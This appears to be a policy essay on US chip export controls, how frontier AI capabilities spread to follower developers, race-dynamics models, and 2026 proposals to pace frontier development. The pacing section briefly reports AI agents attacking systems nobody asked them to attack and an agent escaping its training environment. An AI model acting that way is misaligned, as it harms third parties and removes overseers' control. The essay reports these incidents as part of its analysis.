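DeepSeek has moved the easier part of its work, running models, to Huawei's Ascend chips, which are less suited to training. Serving users on Huawei chips frees Nvidia chips for research. If serving users takes a fifth of a developer's compute, moving all of that work to Ascend leaves 25 percent more compute for everything else. By Greenblatt's formula, that speeds up research by about 11 percent, which is useful but far too little to make up for losing half of the company's chips.

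Critics are probably right that cutting China off from Nvidia chips helps Huawei improve its software, but the cutoff probably won't increase Huawei's chip output soon. Huawei already sells every Ascend AI chip it can make, and its output depends on memory and lithography machines, which other controls restrict. A protected market will matter more if Chinese factories overcome those limits around the end of the decade. By then Huawei would have loyal customers and mature software, and the United States could have lost the Chinese market for good.

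American policy has also changed direction often enough to weaken its effect. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) allowed companies to apply, with case-by-case review, to sell China chips of roughly the H200's class. Under the conditions set out in the Federal Register, buyers must keep unauthorised users from reaching the chips remotely, and sales of each product to China and Macau are capped at half the amount shipped to American customers. Because the cap is a share of American purchases, it stops rising once American customers move to a newer chip.

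Ten days before the rental rule took effect, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extended the suspension of another rule, on the affiliates of blacklisted companies, until January 10, 2027. Chinese companies have made good use of such gaps in the controls before, as DeepSeek did with its A100s and H800s.

Selling China older chips while restricting its rental of newer ones can make sense if the aim is to keep it a generation behind. But an American official who wants to keep some influence might prefer to restrict sales and allow rentals, because a data centre owner in Malaysia can cut off a Chinese customer in a day, while nobody in Washington can disable a chip that is already in Hangzhou. Licences for rented compute, with conditions on its use, would preserve that power. The case-by-case review leaves room for such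 licences, though the bureau's stated purpose is to undermine Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models.

China may also retaliate. Two days before the rule took effect, its Commerce Ministry warned of countermeasures if the United States acted unilaterally, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). If China tightened its new licences for AI technology, it would do little harm to American laboratories, which have stronger models of their own, but countries such as Singapore would lose a supplier of open weights.

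### Slowing China and shaping Korea

Controls on China aim to make its models worse than they would otherwise be. Washington can judge them by how far Chinese models lag, and a complete cut-off is a reasonable option if it lasts and other suppliers join in. Controls that affect a friendly late entrant should be judged differently, because the United States has little reason to want Korean models, for example, to be weak. It does have an interest in what Korea does with its chips, whom it lets use them and how well it protects the models it trains.

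Korea is not on the embargo list or among the countries that now need a licence because of the risk that chips will end up elsewhere, so it can go on buying Nvidia chips, including the 10,000 Vera Rubins for its frontier programme. The November rule affects Korea mainly through its data centres, which would need a licence to supply Chinese companies above the threshold. The Commerce Secretary can also add countries to the high-risk list, and a country that tolerates evasion can lose its favourable treatment. These powers let Washington ask for conditions without refusing a sale.

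Singapore is on the high-risk list, along with Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil, so exporting advanced chips to any of them requires a licence. Chips for companies headquartered in the United States are exempt, as long as the seller reports the sale. A Singaporean university that wants its own cluster therefore has to wait for a licence, while an American cloud company can install the same chips in Singapore without one and rent them out.

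Nvidia stopped shipping servers to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia after the rule appeared, The News International reported. These countries will probably rent more servers from American companies and own fewer. That helps the United States control chips much more than it helps these countries' engineers, who could still learn to train models on rented machines but would depend on foreign companies for access. The rule also doesn't stop Singapore from downloading Alibaba's Qwen.

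Washington has great power over its allies' access to chips because they currently have no other supplier. Huawei isn't exporting, and no ally makes a full substitute for Nvidia's products. Washington has less power over the models its allies use because Chinese open weights are available. June's short suspension of access to Anthropic's models reduced that power further. An American threat to cut off supplies influences an ally only if the ally expects to keep them by complying.

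Korea's purchase is a good example of when export conditions can work. Before the chips ship, the United States can ask for safeguards, such as checks on who uses the cluster and protection against theft of the model weights. Korea has good reason to agree because its frontier programme will need the chips soon after it starts in March 2027. Once the chips are running in Korea, the United States can still withhold the next generation, but Korea could go on training with the ones it has.

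## Keeping the number of frontier developers small

Some supporters of export controls hope that only a few companies will ever be able to build the most powerful AI, because a few can agree on safety rules more easily than many. Whether that is realistic depends on which developers one counts. Only a handful have been at the frontier, meaning they could build capabilities that nobody had before. A larger group can reach a particular dangerous capability, such as expert-level hacking, some months after a leader does. This group can grow quickly even if no new developers reach the frontier.

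### Why cheaper training helps leaders and followers

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain how this happens. They treat a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training compute:

performance = f(investment)

Better chips and algorithms raise f. This has an access effect, because reaching a given performance costs less, and a performance effect, because a given budget buys more performance. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (2020) had drawn the same distinction for training data. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 percent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. By then almost anyone could afford it, but the laboratories with the most compute had used the same improvements to build better systems.

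Suppose two developers can spend $1 billion on a training run, eight more can spend $200 million, and another 40 can spend $20 million. Suppose also that a dangerous capability first appears in a $1 billion run, and that the cost of reaching it then falls tenfold each year, a plausible rate for a follower.

| Time since the capability first appeared | Cost of reaching it | Developers able to reach it | Developers at the frontier |
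|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | 2 | 2 |
| 8 months | $200 million | 10 | 2 |
| 20 months | $20 million | 50 | 2 |

The table assumes that everyone learns of better methods at the same time. Leaders keep some methods secret, which slows the spread of capabilities, but publishing a model's weights speeds it up. If one of the ten developers in the second row publishes its model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware gets the capability a year before the 40 smaller developers could have trained it.

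Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest investors in compute can deal with the most severe risks, at least for a time, because dangerous capabilities will probably appear in their models first. They add that the leaders' advantage shrinks where extra performance stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, have been more than 99 percent accurate since the early 2000s, so a better one is of little use. Some dangers may work the same way, since a model good enough to help make a weapon remains dangerous even when others have stronger models.

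### When extra teams make a race more dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) makes the classic argument for having few developers. In its model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random skill level between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses how much safety work to do, from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Safety work slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI causes no disaster.

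A team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. The team doesn't care who wins if e is 0, and considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices that no team can improve on by changing its own choice alone. If teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own, each of n teams chooses

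safety = μ / (n × e)

or full safety if the formula gives more than 1. When μ and e are both 1, two teams choose 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With four teams it is 75 percent. But if μ is 10, so that skill matters far more than cutting corners, even ten teams choose full safety.

The effect of an extra team also depends on what the teams know about one another's skill. If each team knows only its own skill and μ is large, an extra team can make the race safer, because the best of three teams is usually more skilled than the best of two and can be more cautious. With μ at 10 and e at 1, the chance of disaster falls from 1.3 percent with two teams to 0.7 percent with three. If all the teams know one another's skill, the leader's safety level is its margin over the second team divided by e. An extra team tends to shrink that margin, so the chance of disaster rises from about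 10 percent to about 14 percent. *Racing to the precipice* calls it surprising that knowing more about rivals increases the danger.

AI companies are closest to the last case, because public tests show roughly who is ahead. A late entrant that trails by a year would then have little effect on the leader's caution, while one that trails by two months could have a large effect. The first formula multiplies n by e, so halving the enmity between teams helps as much as halving the number of teams. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* argues that Washington's view of the race as winner-takes-all, which amounts to a high value of e, increases the risk of conflict with China, possibly over Taiwan.

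The model has only one winner, so it leaves out losers who build the same thing a few months later. In the model, teams also cannot copy one another or sign agreements, and safety work always slows development. In practice, developers do copy safety methods, and customers pay for AI models that reliably do what they ask.

### Proposals to slow down together

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic, a leading AI company, asked for a slower race in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). He was worried because AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and because a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, in an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. He thought an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce the danger.

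The plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have, which Anthropic committed to at once. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the speed of progress. Governments would help, since some of these agreements are legally difficult. Third, democracies would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments.

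The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceX's xAI backed the call within a day (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*). Nvidia's Jensen Huang had already objected, and neither the US nor the Chinese government joined.

In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would require risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much stronger model to improve its successors. Amodei still opposes stopping altogether, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

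On November 30 OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman followed with an essay of their own, *People must remain in control of the future*. It proposes limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve, but a developer would have to show it had enough safeguards before passing each limit. OpenAI wants to measure progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game.

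OpenAI says it lost ground to competitors when it paused training and testing of its strongest models in September, after an agent escaped its closed training environment. It wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. But Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not say where the first limit would be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

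In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) supports controlling the speed of AI development but says that nobody yet knows what this would mean in practice. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will struggle to get every frontier developer to agree. Still, four American companies are few enough to attempt an agreement, and an American law could bind all of them. An agreement among 50 developers in 20 countries would be close to impossible.

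### What followers do when the leaders slow down

Suppose the American companies agreed and halved their pace, from 14 points a year on the Epoch index to 7, while the followers changed nothing. The gap formula gives very different results for the three followers described earlier, who all start 8 points behind.

The pure copier would end up 4 points behind instead of 8, with the same seven-month lag. The follower that gains 7 points a year from its own research would narrow the gap until it was negligible. The follower that gains 12 points a year would catch up after about 16 months and then move ahead. An agreement among the current leaders could therefore increase the number of frontier developers.

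AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that American limits would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from. *America First*, a newsletter essay, claims that only the United States can produce a frontier model, and asks whether it could therefore slow down alone. Both arguments hold for a follower that only copies, since its speed always settles at the leader's, but not for one whose own research is faster than the leader's reduced pace. Nobody has measured how fast Chinese laboratories could go without American models.

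The American lead is also short compared with the extra time the proposals are meant to provide. Lifland (2026) estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that a waiting period of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. A 14-day wait, which Anthropic has promised to try, would delay them by about two and four weeks respectively. Lifland, who works at the AI Futures Project, thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress. A lead of several months is too short for that, or even for the year or two that Amodei wants, so the project favours a pause followed by negotiations with China.

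According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei answers that the United States has other ways to hold China back and enough of an advantage to take reasonable precautions. That is a fair answer for delays of two or three months. For longer delays, either the controls must slow China as much as the leaders slow themselves, or China must agree to slow down too.

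Slower leaders also wouldn't give the rest of the world more warning before a new capability spreads. A pure copier's lag stays at about seven months however fast the leaders move, so the capability would arrive later but spread just as soon afterwards. To get more warning, governments and companies would have to lower the copying rate, for instance by keeping new models private for longer or by blocking distillation.

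### Who would hold the power

The strongest objection to keeping the group small is that its members could gain too much power. OpenAI itself says that competition helps prevent a concentration of power. A rule that stopped new companies from reaching the frontier would also protect the existing ones from competitors. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture."

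Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, doubts that the industry can restrain itself. Karpf notes that Amodei was worried enough to ask for a slowdown but not enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Amodei offers bank supervisors as a model for the embedded evaluators, but supervisors can restrain banks because the government can punish those banks severely. Amodei's November outline partly meets this objection because it would let the government block dangerous training and releases.

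Which government has that power matters as much to other countries. If the only frontier developers are American, every other country depends on American policy for the frontier AI it uses in medicine, research and defence, as June's suspension of access to Anthropic's models showed. Those countries can reasonably ask why they should accept a limit that the leaders designed after they got ahead.

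A small group of developers could also make accidents more widespread. If hospitals and banks everywhere ran on two or three models, a flaw in one of them would affect all its users at once. More developers would mean more variety, though this benefit is smaller when followers distil the leaders' models.

### The nuclear comparison

Governments have tried before to limit a dangerous technology to a few states. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, opened for signature in 1968, allowed the five states that had tested a nuclear weapon before 1967 to keep theirs for the time being, and committed them to negotiate on disarmament. The other members gave up the right to build nuclear weapons and accepted inspections in return for a promise of access to peaceful nuclear technology. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, more than 80 years after the first test.

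South Korea and Taiwan, which were also late entrants in shipbuilding and chips, both worked secretly towards a nuclear bomb in the 1970s. They gave up under pressure from the United States, which they relied on for their defence. A capable country can therefore decide to stop if the leading country offers something it values more than the technology and can credibly threaten to withdraw it.

The comparison with nuclear weapons fails mainly on materials. A bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which takes large plants to produce and which inspectors can weigh. Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI, since few companies make them and large clusters are hard to hide. But ordinary businesses buy AI chips by the millions, and a finished model fits on a few disks, so inspectors who find a stolen copy cannot know how many others exist.

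A treaty on nuclear weapons can also rely on a fairly fixed threshold, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb changes little, while the compute needed for a given AI capability may fall six-fold a year. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute propose an agreement led by the United States and China that would limit the scale of training and ban dangerous research, while leaving current AI in use. Verification would be a key part of it, because the parties do not trust each other.

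A limit of 10²⁶ operations would exceed what Anthropic needed for most of its 2026 models. If efficiency kept improving six-fold a year, the limit would have to fall to 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two to block the same capabilities. In early 2026, each team in Korea's contest already had enough chips to perform nearly twice as many operations as the two-year limit in 90 days. Inspectors would soon have to monitor university clusters. Banning the research behind these gains would slow this process, but research is much harder to see from outside than a data centre.

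The two agreements would also affect the states that sign them differently. Nuclear weapons have no use in daily life, so people lose nothing day to day when their country gives up the right to build them. A limit on AI would affect systems that people use every day, unless it exempts existing systems, as Scher and colleagues propose.

### Using the months before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a policy researcher at Georgetown University and former OpenAI board member, argued in a 2025 essay, *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, that stopping the spread of a capability requires increasingly intrusive controls as it gets cheaper to reproduce. She therefore thinks governments should use the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability to adapt.

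For hacking, this means letting defenders use the strongest models first, so that they can find and repair flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues recommend this too, and they want the large developers to test each new model for dangers and tell governments what they find, so that governments can prepare.

The buffer for hacking was four to seven months in 2026. That is long enough for a software company to fix a flaw, but many hospitals and water utilities take longer to install the fix. Defence is much slower in biology, because vaccines and protective equipment take months or years to produce. Pilz and colleagues warn that biotechnology may greatly favour the attacker even when the defender has a better model, and they want governments to restrict the spread of such capabilities.

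Toner's argument is stronger for capabilities that both defenders and attackers can use than for those that help only attackers. The two policies also depend on each other. Delaying the spread by even a few months gives hospitals more time to update their software, but the delay does little good if nobody uses that time.

### Followers as suppliers

How quickly a dangerous capability reaches the public depends heavily on what followers publish. A leader can keep a model private, screen its customers and close accounts, but these controls no longer keep a capability from the public once a follower matches it and releases the weights.

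Moonshot tried to limit the damage by removing material about cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). This lowered the model's score on a hacking test somewhat, but it still did far better than its predecessor. Moonshot published the weights in November.

Moonshot's decision made its model less useful to customers who need the same skills to test their own systems for weaknesses. The method also has limits. A model that programs well can work out a good deal about breaking programs, even if nobody has trained it to. Anyone who has the weights can also train the model further on the missing material, though that takes more skill and money than switching off a content filter.

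A criminal can also use a different open model, such as Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which is good at exploiting software flaws. Moonshot's restraint therefore protects the public only if the makers of the other strong open models hold back too.

There are perhaps half a dozen such companies, and nearly all are Chinese and answer to one government. If China made removing hacking and weapons material a condition of the export licences it is introducing for AI technology, it could do more to slow the spread of dangerous capabilities than the United States could alone.

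### Would guaranteed access persuade late entrants to stop?

Countries that lead in AI could offer a deal modeled on the peaceful-use part of the nuclear bargain. They would guarantee other countries access to their best models, and in return those countries would not build frontier models of their own.

An American guarantee would probably work for states that mainly want to use AI. Singapore has already moved from training its own models to adapting foreign ones, and Taiwan hardly tried to train its own. It would not work for China, which competes with the United States and would not trust it.

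Korea has a frontier programme partly to defend against cyberattacks that weaker models can't stop. A guarantee of access to the leaders' models would therefore have to include their strongest hacking models, which they restrict most tightly even at home. Korea also wants trained engineers and an AI industry of its own, which a subscription to a foreign model such as Claude wouldn't provide.

Any guarantee also depends on future governments. In the 1970s Iran bought a share in a uranium enrichment plant in France. After the 1979 revolution it never received the enriched uranium it expected, and Iranian officials later cited this as a reason to enrich their own. The United States could suspend an AI guarantee even more easily, because a company can close a foreign account in minutes. Running the leader's model on jointly guarded machines in the ally's territory might make the guarantee more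 credible, but it would increase the risk of theft.

A guarantee might therefore reduce what late entrants spend without ending their efforts. A country that could still train a respectable model would be better off if the leader broke its promise, and the leader would know this.

### Whose consent a limit would need

A limit on frontier development today would need the agreement of the United States and China. AI Impacts, a research group, lists the heads of OpenAI, xAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with China's leader, among the people who would have to agree to a pause, and asks why they could not settle it by talking to one another. But an American company cannot speak for its competitors, and a private agreement to restrict output may break competition law, so the US government would have to take part.

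After a state visit in September, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, a small step that Amodei welcomed. The hotline would give the two governments practice in telling each other about accidents, but it would not limit training.

Over several years, more countries would have to agree to a limit on training runs. One of the American licences for the Gulf states covers 35,000 advanced chips, more than twice the number needed for a run of 10²⁶ operations. The United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia would therefore have to accept a limit at that level, or Washington would have to write it into their licences. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Korea and Japan supply machines, processors and memory that the leaders can't easily replace, and could demand something in return for helping to enforce the limit. Korea's own agreement to the limit will also matter once its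 Vera Rubin chips are working.
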